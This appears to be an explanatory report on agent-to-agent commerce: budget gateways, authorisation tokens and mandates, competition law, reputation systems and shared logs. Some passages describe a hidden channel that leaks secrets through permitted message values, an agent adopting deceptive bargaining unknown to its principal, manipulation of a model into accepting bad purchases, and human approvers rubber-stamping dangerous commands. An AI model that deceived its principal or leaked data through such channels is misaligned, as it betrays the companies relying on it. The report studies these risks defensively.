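After a disrupted flight, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms for one night and has a budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED). No single hotel has enough rooms, so the airline negotiates with three competing hotels. Hotel A opens at AED 640 a room, the airline counters with AED 560, and they settle on AED 600. The airline accepts the other two hotels' opening offers.

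| Hotel | Rooms | Price per room (AED) | Reserved (AED) | Budget left (AED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 600 | 72,000 | 128,000 |
| B | 100 | 580 | 58,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 80 | 650 | 52,000 | 18,000 |

The airline's agents cannot sign an acceptance themselves. They submit it to a gateway, a program that controls the signing key and the budget. The gateway accepts an offer only if:

money committed + money reserved + maximum cost of the new offer ≤ budget

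The maximum cost includes any cancellation charge, and the gateway rejects any offer whose cost has no upper limit. If the airline accepts hotel C's offer before hotel A or hotel B has confirmed, the sum is 0 + 130,000 + 52,000 = AED 182,000, which is within the budget.

The gateway checks the budget and reserves the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two acceptances submitted at the same moment could both pass the check against the same AED 70,000. Each hotel's gateway checks and allocates its rooms the same way.

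### Tying an acceptance to one exact offer

The negotiation with hotel A produced three prices, so an acceptance that read only "we accept your offer" could lead to a dispute over which price the airline had accepted. In Talea, each revised offer is a new record, and the acceptance cites the address and hash of the offer it answers. The hotel's confirmation cites the acceptance in the same way.

Each internal check also refers to one exact offer. If the airline's compliance service approved the AED 640 offer and the hotel then changed the cancellation terms, the approval would not cover the new version. In the bearings case, the distributor's acceptance could cite the hash of the order for 4,000 bearings at £8,400.

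These citations show what the companies agreed to, but they don't prove that the hotel has set the rooms aside, because the hotel could have signed a false confirmation.

Suppose the deadline passes and the airline has heard nothing from hotel A. The hotel may have let the offer lapse, or it may have confirmed in time, with the message delayed. The airline cannot tell which, so its gateway keeps the AED 72,000 reserved until it receives either a signed confirmation or a signed notice that the hotel has closed the offer. The hotel's gateway can issue only one of the two.

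If the airline's gateway released the money at the deadline, the airline might spend it on 120 rooms at a fourth hotel. Hotel A's late confirmation would then bring the total to AED 254,000. Eberhardt and Habiba found the same kind of failure in a simplified computer model of two deals, where releasing funds at a timeout left a confirmed booking without the money to pay for it. With all the rules in place, the model never exceeded the budget or the number of rooms in any state it could reach. However, a hotel that never answers can tie up the airline's money indefinitely.

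### Who can see each deal

The airline wants to keep each hotel from seeing the other hotels' offers, the airline's total budget and the number of rooms it still needs. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was 80 rooms short could raise its price. But an auditor who later joins on the airline's side must be able to find out why hotel A received AED 600 a room and hotel C received AED 650.

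Talea therefore puts each deal in a separate thread, a series of linked records that only the airline and one hotel can read. No thread mentions the other deals or the disrupted flight. The airline also keeps a private signed record that cites all three threads. The threads don't cite that record, so a hotel cannot follow a link from its own deal to the others.

Eberhardt and Habiba compared this arrangement with ordinary signed messages between the airline and each hotel.

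| Participant | What it can verify in Talea | What it could verify with signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each hotel, including its auditor | Its own deal | The same |
| The airline's planning agent | All three deals and how they fit together | The same, from three message logs and its own data |
| The airline's auditor, joining later | All three deals and how they fit together | The same, if the airline saved a record linking the deals and gave the auditor access |

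The study's main result follows from what each hotel may know. When the airline withholds everything about the other deals, the hotel is left with the messages it exchanged with the airline, which are already in its own log. A common record could add the fact that the three deals are one purchase against one budget, but the airline has to hide exactly that. Among competitors, the shared record therefore splits into two-party threads that only the airline can join together.

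The AT Protocol lacks the access control for individual records that Talea needs, so anyone who can reach one of its distribution servers can read everything the server carries. But Eberhardt and Habiba argue that a protocol with such controls would lead to the same result, because the split comes from the business requirement that the hotels not see each other's terms. Better technology could enforce that requirement more reliably, but it would not let any hotel read more.

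The result may not hold when the parties cooperate on one deal. A buyer, a supplier and a compliance service that works for both could agree to read the same thread, which would let the service confirm that the buyer accepted the version the service had checked. Eberhardt and Habiba did not examine such a case. Even cooperating companies would probably withhold some information. For example, a carrier that delivers the bearings needs to know their weight but not their price.

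### What a counter-offer gives away

Talea's design also limits what the airline's agents can reveal in their messages. A private planning agent sees the bids and the budget, and a separate agent talks to the hotels. Between them, a fixed program builds each outgoing message from an approved work order, which might release the airport, the dates and the number of rooms. Eberhardt and Habiba tested this program on 18 work orders, each with 48 versions of the airline's private data. For each work order, the message was identical across all 48 versions.

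This protection depends on the work order itself containing no secrets, but a counter-offer can reveal one. If the airline always counters at 12.5% below a hotel's opening price, it offers hotel A AED 560, which reveals nothing about the other hotels. Suppose instead that it undercuts the lowest rival bid, hotel B's AED 580, by AED 20. The counter-offer is again AED 560, but hotel A can now work out its rival's price if it knows or guesses the rule.

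A message that leaks a secret can be identical to an ordinary one, so no filter on their contents could pass one and stop the other. Eberhardt and Habiba demonstrated this with a work order for 20 rooms if a secret bit was 0 and 21 rooms if it was 1. Both numbers passed the range check, and the recipient learned the bit from whichever number was sent. A price field with 256 permitted values could carry eight such bits.

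A person could set the counter-offer, but anyone who had read the bids could reveal them the same way. The airline could also limit how much each counter-offer can reveal. If it allowed only AED 550 or AED 600, for example, the choice of price would reveal at most one bit of information.

The airline could also replace bargaining with a sealed-bid tender, in which it announces the rules in advance and each hotel submits one price. The losing hotels would still learn that someone beat them. If the airline pays the winner the second-lowest price, the payment also reveals a rival's bid. Talea's design includes neither a limit of this kind nor a tender.

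### The benefit nobody has measured

Eberhardt and Habiba hypothesised that a shared record helps companies reconstruct decisions and recover from interruptions better than signed two-party messages do. Their study measured no such benefit. In the test environment, a restarted weather agent answered a follow-up question by reading the earlier conversation, but they did not compare this with another design. The rules that protect the budget would also work with ordinary messages, so they are not evidence for sharing.

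The remaining hypothesis is narrower. Within a single organisation, people and agents who join after a decision, or return after an interruption, may be able to reconstruct the decision more completely and quickly from a shared record than from two-party messages. Eberhardt and Habiba propose an experiment in which both designs have the same controls and the same record linking the deals. It would measure what share of the necessary records each participant can retrieve and verify, and how long it takes to establish the outcome. If the designs performed equally well, the airline could keep ordinary message logs and add a private record that links them.

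### Hiding details while keeping the evidence

The simplest way to protect a spending limit is to authorise one exact transaction. Talea's airline gateway would give hotel A a signed mandate that covers only this booking and doesn't mention the total budget. The manufacturer could do the same for an order of exactly £8,400. The distributor would learn nothing new about the limit, but it would have to trust the manufacturer's gateway to have checked the order against it. An arbitrator could inspect the limit later.

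Companies can hide other details with cryptography or by changing the identifiers in the record, but each method still leaks some information. Kühlewind and Birkholz examine several of these methods in the privacy analysis of their draft architecture.

**Publishing only hashes.** A transparency log can hold a signed hash of a conversation while the companies keep the text private. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the entry still reveals when an interaction took place. Three entries from the airline within minutes of a cancelled flight would suggest that it was looking for rooms. A plain hash may not hide a short message. If a rival knows the standard wording of an offer and that the price is a whole number below AED 1,000, it can hash all 999 possibilities and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

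The companies can encrypt a record so that only a named auditor can read it. Outsiders may still see when the record appeared and how large it is, and the auditor sees everything in it. The encryption also has to last, because other parties may have kept copies of a published record. Someone who steals the auditor's key years later could read those copies even if the original has been deleted.

The trace identifier that lets an auditor link the records of a job also lets partners link them. If the airline used one identifier for all three deals, two hotels that compared records would see that they had bid for the same job. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each partner, or encrypting the common one so that only an auditor can read it. The hotels could still guess the connection from the date, the airport and the timing of the requests.

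The linking fields that pass between companies reveal more than which job they belong to. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the trace identifier shows that there is a larger workflow and roughly how big it is. The delegation chain identifies everyone who took part earlier, at least by pseudonym, and the parent identifiers show how the work branched. They note that people already use similar data from ordinary software traces to profile accounts and look for weaknesses.

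The manufacturer could replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code when the order leaves the company, and keep the key. The distributor would see that the order had some history but could not check who had approved it, and would depend on the manufacturer to keep the key and produce it honestly in a dispute. If the manufacturer sent a signed hash of the key with the order, the distributor could detect any later substitution.

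**Selective disclosure** lets a company reveal some fields of a signed document and hide the rest. The issuer hashes each field together with a random value and signs the list of hashes. To reveal a field, the holder supplies its text and random value, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks it against the signed list. The manufacturer could show that the sub-agent may place orders until 14:30 while hiding the £9,000 limit, but then the distributor could not check the price against that limit. In this basic form, recipients can see how many fields are hidden, and two recipients who compare lists can tell that they hold the same document. With 32-byte hashes, the list for a ten-field document takes 320 bytes.

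A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The manufacturer could use one to prove to the distributor that £8,400 was within the signed limit without disclosing the limit. The distributor would still learn that the limit was at least £8,400. If it could request such a proof for any amount, it could find the limit by repeatedly halving the range, since 18 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number among 262,144. The manufacturer should therefore prove only the claim required for the order.

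A zero-knowledge proof can be valid even if it rests on false data, such as a false approval. Proving a comparison between two numbers takes little computation, but proving that a large language model produced a particular answer takes far more. Neither Eberhardt and Habiba nor Kühlewind and Birkholz report measurements of the overhead of these proofs or of selective disclosure.

None of these methods solves the problem of the counter-offer, because hotel A has to be able to read the price of AED 560, and that price gives hotel B away.

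### When sharing breaks competition law

Suppose the airline put all three deals on a board that every hotel could read. Hotels in the EU might then break competition law, even if they never agreed to fix prices. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note on current law, explains that an exchange of information between competitors can be an infringement in its own right if it can reduce uncertainty about how they will behave. Information about prices, costs and capacity is sensitive, and a single exchange can be enough for an infringement.

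A cartel is hard to sustain when its members can undercut each other in secret. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that shared information helps competitors settle on a common price, notice when someone departs from it and retaliate. The OECD suggests that AI agents could make collusion harder if they negotiate privately for consumers, because sellers would find it harder to see each other's offers. A record of those negotiations open to all the sellers would remove that benefit.

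EU law presumes that a company that receives a competitor's sensitive information and stays in the market will use it, so a hotel could not protect itself simply by staying silent. To rebut the presumption, the company has to distance itself publicly from the exchange or report it to the authorities. A company also cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm set the price.

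A detailed record could even help prove the case against the hotel. In *Eturas*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the operator of an online booking system had told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts at 3%, then changed the software to apply the cap. The court held that the message could count against agencies that knew of it and did not distance themselves from it, but that the software change alone did not prove they knew. A log showing that a hotel's agent had opened its rivals' offers might supply that proof of knowledge.

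The airline's position is less clear. The European Union notes that a customer can act as a hub that passes information between competing suppliers, and that liability depends on what each party knew and intended. Hotel B would not be liable if the airline passed on its bid without telling it and hotel B could not reasonably have foreseen this. That defence would be much weaker if hotel B knew its rivals could read the board. The airline could be liable if it meant to help the hotels restrict competition. An airline that uses one bid to push down another normally wants the hotels to compete, so ordinary bargaining is probably safer than a common board.

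Removing names or publishing only averages may not keep each company's information secret. If two hotels bid and the airline publishes the average price, each hotel can use its own bid to calculate the other's. The OECD cites economic research showing that even total sales figures can sustain almost perfect collusion if companies can infer from them what their rivals did. Older information is generally safer. Under the EU guidelines, information may count as historical if it is several times older than the industry's usual contract length or pricing cycle.

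The US case against RealPage shows how far such restrictions can go. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords, relied on nonpublic information shared by competing landlords. RealPage settled without a trial or an admission. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) requires RealPage, with narrow exceptions, to stop using other landlords' nonpublic data when its software generates rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The software also may not show one landlord another's nonpublic data, even if the data is old, anonymous or combined with other data.

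The settlement now appears to be in force. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported final approval on 18 May in its headline, although its summary called the approval preliminary. In a July filing in the same case, the US Department of Justice described the judgment as entered. The terms bind only RealPage, but a company that stores agent records for several competitors could face similar demands if it used one customer's records to advise another on prices.

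The two-party record in the bearings dispute carries less risk because the manufacturer and the distributor are customer and supplier, not competitors. The risk would grow if competing distributors used the same log operator and could see each other's orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) advises companies that need to pool sensitive records to have a separate team or an outside party handle them. The OECD cautions that such safeguards reduce the risk, but companies may still be liable if sensitive information reaches competitors.

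Keeping competitors out of a shared record can also be unlawful if they need the information to compete. The European Union gives the example of Insurance Ireland, whose pool of car insurance claims helped insurers detect fraud. The participating insurers held 98% of the market, so an insurer without access could be at a serious disadvantage.

EU law lets competitors share information that is necessary and proportionate for a lawful joint project. An exchange that restricts competition can also be legal if it benefits consumers enough and meets the other conditions for an exemption. As one example of a possible benefit, the EU cites online marketplaces warning each other about sellers of counterfeit goods. Companies might be able to justify sharing records of agents' misconduct on similar grounds, particularly if they left out prices and other commercial terms.

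## Can a good record justify giving an agent more permission?

A company can use a record to check whether an agent was authorised to do something, or to decide what the agent may do next. These uses need different evidence. The entries tracing the order for 4,000 bearings back to the buyer's approval show that the sub-agent was allowed to place it, but not that the sub-agent buys well. The manufacturer would need to see many more orders before it could judge whether to raise the £9,000 limit.

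### How authority passes between companies

Many online services issue access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The Internet-Draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard to agents. Its tokens identify both the agent and the person it acts for, so a service can consider both when deciding whether to allow a request.

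A token that the manufacturer issued for its own systems means nothing to the distributor. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, assume that neither side's credentials count on the other side until the two have explicitly established trust. Once they have, the purchasing agent can exchange one token for another:

1. The agent presents its token to the manufacturer's authorisation server, which issues a signed grant addressed to the distributor. The grant can be narrower than the token and cover, for example, one order of up to £9,000.
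2. The agent presents the grant to the distributor's authorisation server. That server checks the signature and the distributor's own policy, then issues a new token.
3. The agent places the order with the new token, which works only at the distributor.

A token exchange can remove authority but should never add any. The distributor can narrow the token's authority again by swapping it for a transaction token, tied to one order and its amount, for use among its internal services. Someone who found the transaction token in a log could not use it to place a larger order.

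Kasselman and colleagues also require approvals to go through the authorisation server. If the buyer clicks "approve" in a chat window, the agent must still get a grant from the server for that approval before it orders anything. An arbitrator can then check the grant, which is better evidence than a line in the harness's log.

In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which originated at Google, the authorisation is a signed document called a mandate. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs an open mandate, which sets limits such as a budget and names the agent's key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant checks the purchase against the limits on what the agent may buy, and the payment companies check it against the limits on what the agent may spend. They must do this with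 ordinary code, because a language model might be manipulated into accepting a bad purchase. Each side returns a signed receipt, whether it accepts or refuses.

AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it could not document the purchasing agent's handover to the sub-agent. It also doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates in case of a dispute. An agent must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt, but a merchant cannot tell from its own copy whether the agent has already used the mandate elsewhere.

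*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AP2 and three other protocols. Their security depends on keeping the authorisation, payment and service consistent across all parties and stages, so checking each message in isolation is not enough. The rules may still change, because the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, began work in April on specifications that draw on AP2 and a Mastercard design.

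### A spending limit that changed during the negotiation

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a valid authorisation can go out of date. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

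The table shows how a good record of the case might look, with illustrative dates and a final price of $18,000.

| Entry | Time | Event | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | The permission system allows purchases of up to $20,000 (version 1) | $20,000 |
| 2 | Monday 09:05 | The agent reads version 1 and starts negotiating | $20,000 |
| 3 | Wednesday 11:00 | The company lowers the limit (version 2) | $10,000 |
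| 4 | Thursday 15:00 | The agent accepts a price of $18,000, citing version 1 | $10,000 |

Entry 3, an authorisation transition, shows that the purchase was over the limit. The version number in entry 4 shows that this happened because the agent was relying on a permission the company had replaced the day before. Without that number, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had missed the change or had seen it and ignored it. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit log, including the agent, the action, the decision and any revocation, but not the version of the permission that the agent relied on, so a company would have to add it.

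The record only helps explain the mistake afterwards. To prevent it, the company could make the agent's gateway reread the limit in the same indivisible step as the acceptance. It could also issue credentials that last an hour, so the agent would have picked up the new limit at its first renewal after Wednesday's change. Kasselman and colleagues describe a third option, in which the permission system sends a notice of each change and recipients must stop relying on the old authorisation, including any saved copy.

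The seller's side needs the notice too. If the agent held an open mandate for $20,000 that was valid until Friday, the payment companies would have found nothing wrong with an $18,000 purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but a four-day negotiation seems to need a mandate that lasts as long. The company could avoid this by letting the agent negotiate without the power to buy, then signing a mandate for the agreed price.

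Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the agreed terms before committing and the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. These measures would have helped only if someone at the company had looked at the price in time. If no one did, the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

### Permissions that depend on history

Some access rules use the record directly. In 1989, Brewer and Nash described the Chinese Wall policy for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may open the confidential files of either of two rival banks, but after opening one bank's files, they may not open the other's. A manufacturer could apply the same rule to its agents by barring an agent that has read one distributor's bid from negotiating with a rival distributor.

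A spending limit can depend on history in the same way. If each order may cost up to $10,000, an agent can buy $50,000 worth of servers in five orders, whereas the same limit on the week's total would stop it after the first. Rules like these need a complete record because a missing entry would give the agent access or money it should not have, as well as weakening any investigation.

Companies also use logs to take permissions away. Amazon Web Services, for example, offers a tool that drafts a narrower set of permissions from up to 90 days of logged activity. If a purchasing agent has 40 permissions and has used nine, removing the other 31 limits the damage an attacker could do by taking it over. But the company might also remove a permission the agent needs only once a year, such as access to the annual stocktake. And if the agent has been misusing one of the nine, that permission will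 look necessary because the log shows the agent using it.

Trimming permissions works because a log can show directly that a permission went unused. Justifying a new permission from a log is much harder, because a log of orders below £9,000 contains no examples of the agent handling £90,000.

### How people widen an agent's autonomy

In practice, people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

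Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the default settings require approval for each action, so part of the change may be people changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable were also probably less likely to reach 750 sessions.

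At Anthropic, giving the agent more freedom coincided with better results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Evidence from open-source software is less reassuring. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward everyone.

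The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests that they were checking less carefully. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality over time, so approvals may have risen because the agents improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of the same behaviour, suggests that the change may be too small to show up in simple statistics about the wording of reviewers' comments, so a company may not be able to spot careless approvals that way.

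*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that tested people's attention to permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people who are may be more careful. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. An entry marked "approved" is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the action. A company judging its purchasing agent should count a purchase as clean only after checking what arrived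 and what it cost.

### What 300 clean purchases prove

Suppose the company has done this for 300 of the agent's purchases and found nothing wrong. If each purchase has the same chance p of going wrong, and the purchases are independent, then the chance that n purchases in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

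(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 purchases, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the agent would have had less than about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

If a failed purchase loses the whole price, a 1% failure rate means an expected loss of $100 on each $10,000 order.

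| Clean purchases | Failure rate is below | Highest expected loss on a $10,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $10 |

A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Whether $100 is acceptable depends on what the agent saves. If it saves $150 of staff time per order, the company comes out ahead on average even in the worst case consistent with the record. The company should still expect occasional losses, since a 1% failure rate means a 63% chance of losing at least one of the next 100 orders.

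The purchases may be less independent than they look. If the agent repeated ten standard orders 30 times each, and it handles each standard order the same way every time, the record contains only ten independent trials and the limit rises to 26%. The limit also assumes that the company's checks catch every failure. If they would catch only half, the limit for 300 independent clean purchases doubles to 2%.

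### When the past stops being a guide

The calculation applies to the agent that made the purchases. If the company switches to a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions, the new version has made no purchases, so n is zero. The old record is still some evidence, because the two versions may behave alike, but the formula can't determine how much weight to give it. Before letting the new version spend money, the company could give it the information from past purchases and compare its decisions with the old ones. This would test it on familiar situations, but the sellers in a replay could not respond to anything new it said.

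The 1% limit may also not hold for larger orders, because they often involve custom specifications and staged payments, and they attract more determined fraudsters. Even if it did hold, the expected loss on a $1 million order would be up to $10,000. A record of buying standard servers is also weak evidence of how well the agent would negotiate a maintenance contract.

More data won't help if the other side is behaving well only until the stakes rise. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal. A seller might make a $50 profit on each of 300 honest orders, then take payment for a $250,000 order and ship nothing. It would have earned $15,000 while building its reputation. All 300 entries would be true, but a buyer couldn't have ruled out the fraud even with 3,000 of them.

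The seller's owner might plan this from the start. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can also arrive at a deceptive bargaining strategy while running, without its principal asking for it or knowing about it. The owner's good reputation would then not guarantee that the agent is honest.

### Sharing reputations between companies

Few companies will ever make 300 purchases from one seller's agent, but 30 companies that had each made ten could pool their records. Reputation of this kind has value in markets between people. In a 2006 experiment on eBay, Resnick and colleagues had an established seller offer matched lots of vintage postcards under both his usual name and new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name.

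A bad reputation deters cheating less if the seller can discard it. Friedman and Resnick modelled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) with strangers who meet at random, can cheat each other and can change their names for free. If everyone trusted newcomers, a cheat could take a new name after each fraud and be trusted again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve significantly more cooperation than this.

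An honest agent startup with a good product might have to accept small orders and prepayment terms for months because buyers could not distinguish it from a fraudster returning under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee, which would let buyers trust newcomers but would keep out those who couldn't afford it. They also proposed giving each participant only one free identity.

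A developer can create a new identity for an agent in seconds, so a reputation for honesty should belong to the company behind the agent. That makes a fresh start harder, although registering a new company is not very hard either. A reputation for competence should belong to the particular version of the agent, since an honest owner can still release a bad update. If a single score combined the two, someone reading it could not tell which one had changed.

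Histories can also be faked. A fraudster who controls two companies could have their agents trade with each other 300 times, with genuine signatures and receipts for every deal. At $2 in fees per trade, the history would cost $600. A buyer could give less weight to trades between related companies and look for evidence from outsiders such as carriers, but it would need to know who owned each company.

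Reid and colleagues see the same weakness in reputation pools for agents. If scores come from agents' reports about each other, groups of agents can inflate their own scores or lower a rival's, and no operator is responsible for the result.

These systems have had little testing so far. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described the identity registries and reputation mechanisms in open environments as largely immature. Project NANDA at MIT is developing a registry that would list agents' accuracy, timeliness and incident counts. Reid and colleagues give only a hypothetical example of an agent checking such a score before a deal. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents have registered themselves in public directories so that other agents can find them. This shows that agents can use a registry, but not that a listing predicts good conduct.

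Payment networks are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. This helps establish the agent's identity and authority, which a reputation system would need, but Agent Pay doesn't rate how the agent behaves.

### Limiting the damage

A company that can't rely on a seller's history can ask for a bond, which is money that the seller forfeits if it cheats. For a seller that cares only about money, the bond has to satisfy:

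B ≥ G / d

B is the bond, G is what the seller would gain by cheating, and d is the chance that the buyer could prove the cheating and collect. If the seller could gain $10,000 and the buyer had an 80% chance of proving its case and collecting, the bond would have to be at least $12,500. If a poor shared record reduced that chance to 20%, the bond would have to be at least $50,000. A good shared record therefore makes it cheaper for an honest newcomer with no history to offer security.

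The buyer can also cap its exposure, which is the total value of orders it has paid for but not yet received. With a cap of $10,000, the seller that planned to disappear with $250,000 could take at most $10,000. The cap has to apply to all of one owner's agents combined, or the owner could still take $250,000 by using 25 agents. Reid and colleagues recommend setting such limits, and the conditions for withdrawing, in advance for each type of counterparty.

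Old history can expire, so that a seller has to keep behaving well and a company doesn't judge today's agent by the conduct of an earlier version. The drawback is a smaller sample. An agent that makes 40 purchases a month would have 120 in a three-month window, and the failure-rate limit would be 2.5% even if it had made thousands of clean purchases before that.

A company can require a person's approval for the largest commitments. In the Claude Code results, users rejected only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests asking rarely and showing the whole deal. Some of that gap must exist because plans are more debatable than routine commands. But a buyer who sees two complete purchase agreements a week will probably read them more carefully than one who clicks through 200 orders a day. The threshold for requiring approval should apply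 to the running total for each seller, so that an agent can't avoid review by splitting a large purchase into small ones.

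## How does a shared record affect the agents that read it?

Once agents act on a record while they work, it is also shared state, and a mistake in it can cause new ones. If the stock-planning board shows a shortage of 4,000 bearings when the true figure is 400, a purchasing agent that reads it will order 3,600 too many. If the record were only an archive, read by auditors and usually after something had gone wrong, the same mistake may lead an auditor to blame the wrong company, but no agent would order bearings because of it.

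### Blackboards, shared memories and event logs

A blackboard is a common workspace to which agents post requests and findings. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a main agent posts a request without addressing it to a particular agent, and each helper agent decides whether it can answer. The helpers reply on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so they don't influence each other.

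In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the agents communicate only through a shared blackboard. They include a critic that points out errors, a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions, and a cleaner that deletes useless messages. A company that also wanted to use the blackboard as evidence would have to keep the deleted messages.

A shared memory lets agents use lessons from earlier tasks. One purchasing agent might note that a distributor quotes in boxes of ten, and another could look up the note weeks later.

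An event log stores every change, and software works out the current state by replaying the changes in order. Suppose the board's log shows a shortage of 4,000 bearings at 13:00 and a correction to 400 at 13:49. Replaying the whole log gives 400, while stopping at 13:39 gives 4,000, which is what the purchasing agent saw. This works without a saved copy of the board from that time. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes storing the model's replies too, so that a replay reuses them instead of calling the model again. *ESAA* (2026) describes a software project in which four agents worked at the same time on 50 tasks, and replaying the 86 logged events reproduced the project's state.

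### Shared workspaces compared with direct messages

Salemi and colleagues tested their blackboard on three sets of data-science problems in which the agents first had to find the right files in a large collection. Its success rate was 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. The alternatives included a system in which a central agent assigned each job to a helper. The blackboard changed where the agents communicated and also let helpers volunteer for jobs, so the gain may have come from the volunteering.

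*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the channels more directly. It split the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents, which could communicate through shared files, direct messages or broadcasts to the whole team. The table shows the success rates.

| Model | Shared files | Direct messages | Broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 38.9% | 40.4% |
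| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 20.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

With all three models, agents did worse using shared files than direct messages. They passed on about as much information through files as through broadcasts, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents did worse because they had trouble reasoning about the shared state. These models are well behind current ones, and newer agents may do better.

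Adding messaging to a shared workspace doesn't always help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a messaging tool made no difference to the strongest teams and lowered one weaker team's score by 7.1 points. The harness rejected about half of the weaker agents' messages, typically because they were badly formatted or addressed to an agent that didn't exist.

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain from reading other agents' logs. In its test, six agents added type annotations to a large codebase. In one arrangement, they coordinated only by message. In the other, a supervisor agent also read all their logs, passed on useful fixes and warned them about duplicated work. The supervised team completed 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens. The test covered a single task and doesn't separate the value of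 the logs from the value of having a supervisor.

Unfiltered shared memories can make agents perform worse. In *CoMem*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) added six earlier memory designs to four multi-agent systems. On a set of planning problems, the systems succeeded less often with memory than without it in 19 of 24 comparisons, by up to 20 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to unverified notes from trial and error. Their own design keeps a note private until its owner has used it a minimum number of times with at least average results. It raised success on the same problems by 1.7 to 9.4 points. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) also reports better results when agents condensed their experience before sharing it.

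### Recovering after an interruption

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested recovery. They stopped an unusually slow agent after it had processed 1,184 of 2,000 folders, then gave its log to a second agent. The second agent spent 31 seconds working out what remained and why the first had been slow. It then finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds without repeating any work. This was a single run, and it did not test the hypothesis that participants who join late reconstruct decisions better from a shared record.

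Rebuilding the state itself is quick. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports a median recovery time of 7.4 milliseconds across 433 coding conversations.

An action under way at the time of the crash is harder to deal with. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a tool may keep running after the harness fails, so a call marked as interrupted can still finish later. If the manufacturer's harness crashed just after sending the order for 4,000 bearings, repeating the order could bring the total to 8,000. LogAct therefore doesn't repeat an unfinished action automatically, but first prompts the model to examine the log and the outside systems.

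### How one accepted cheat spread

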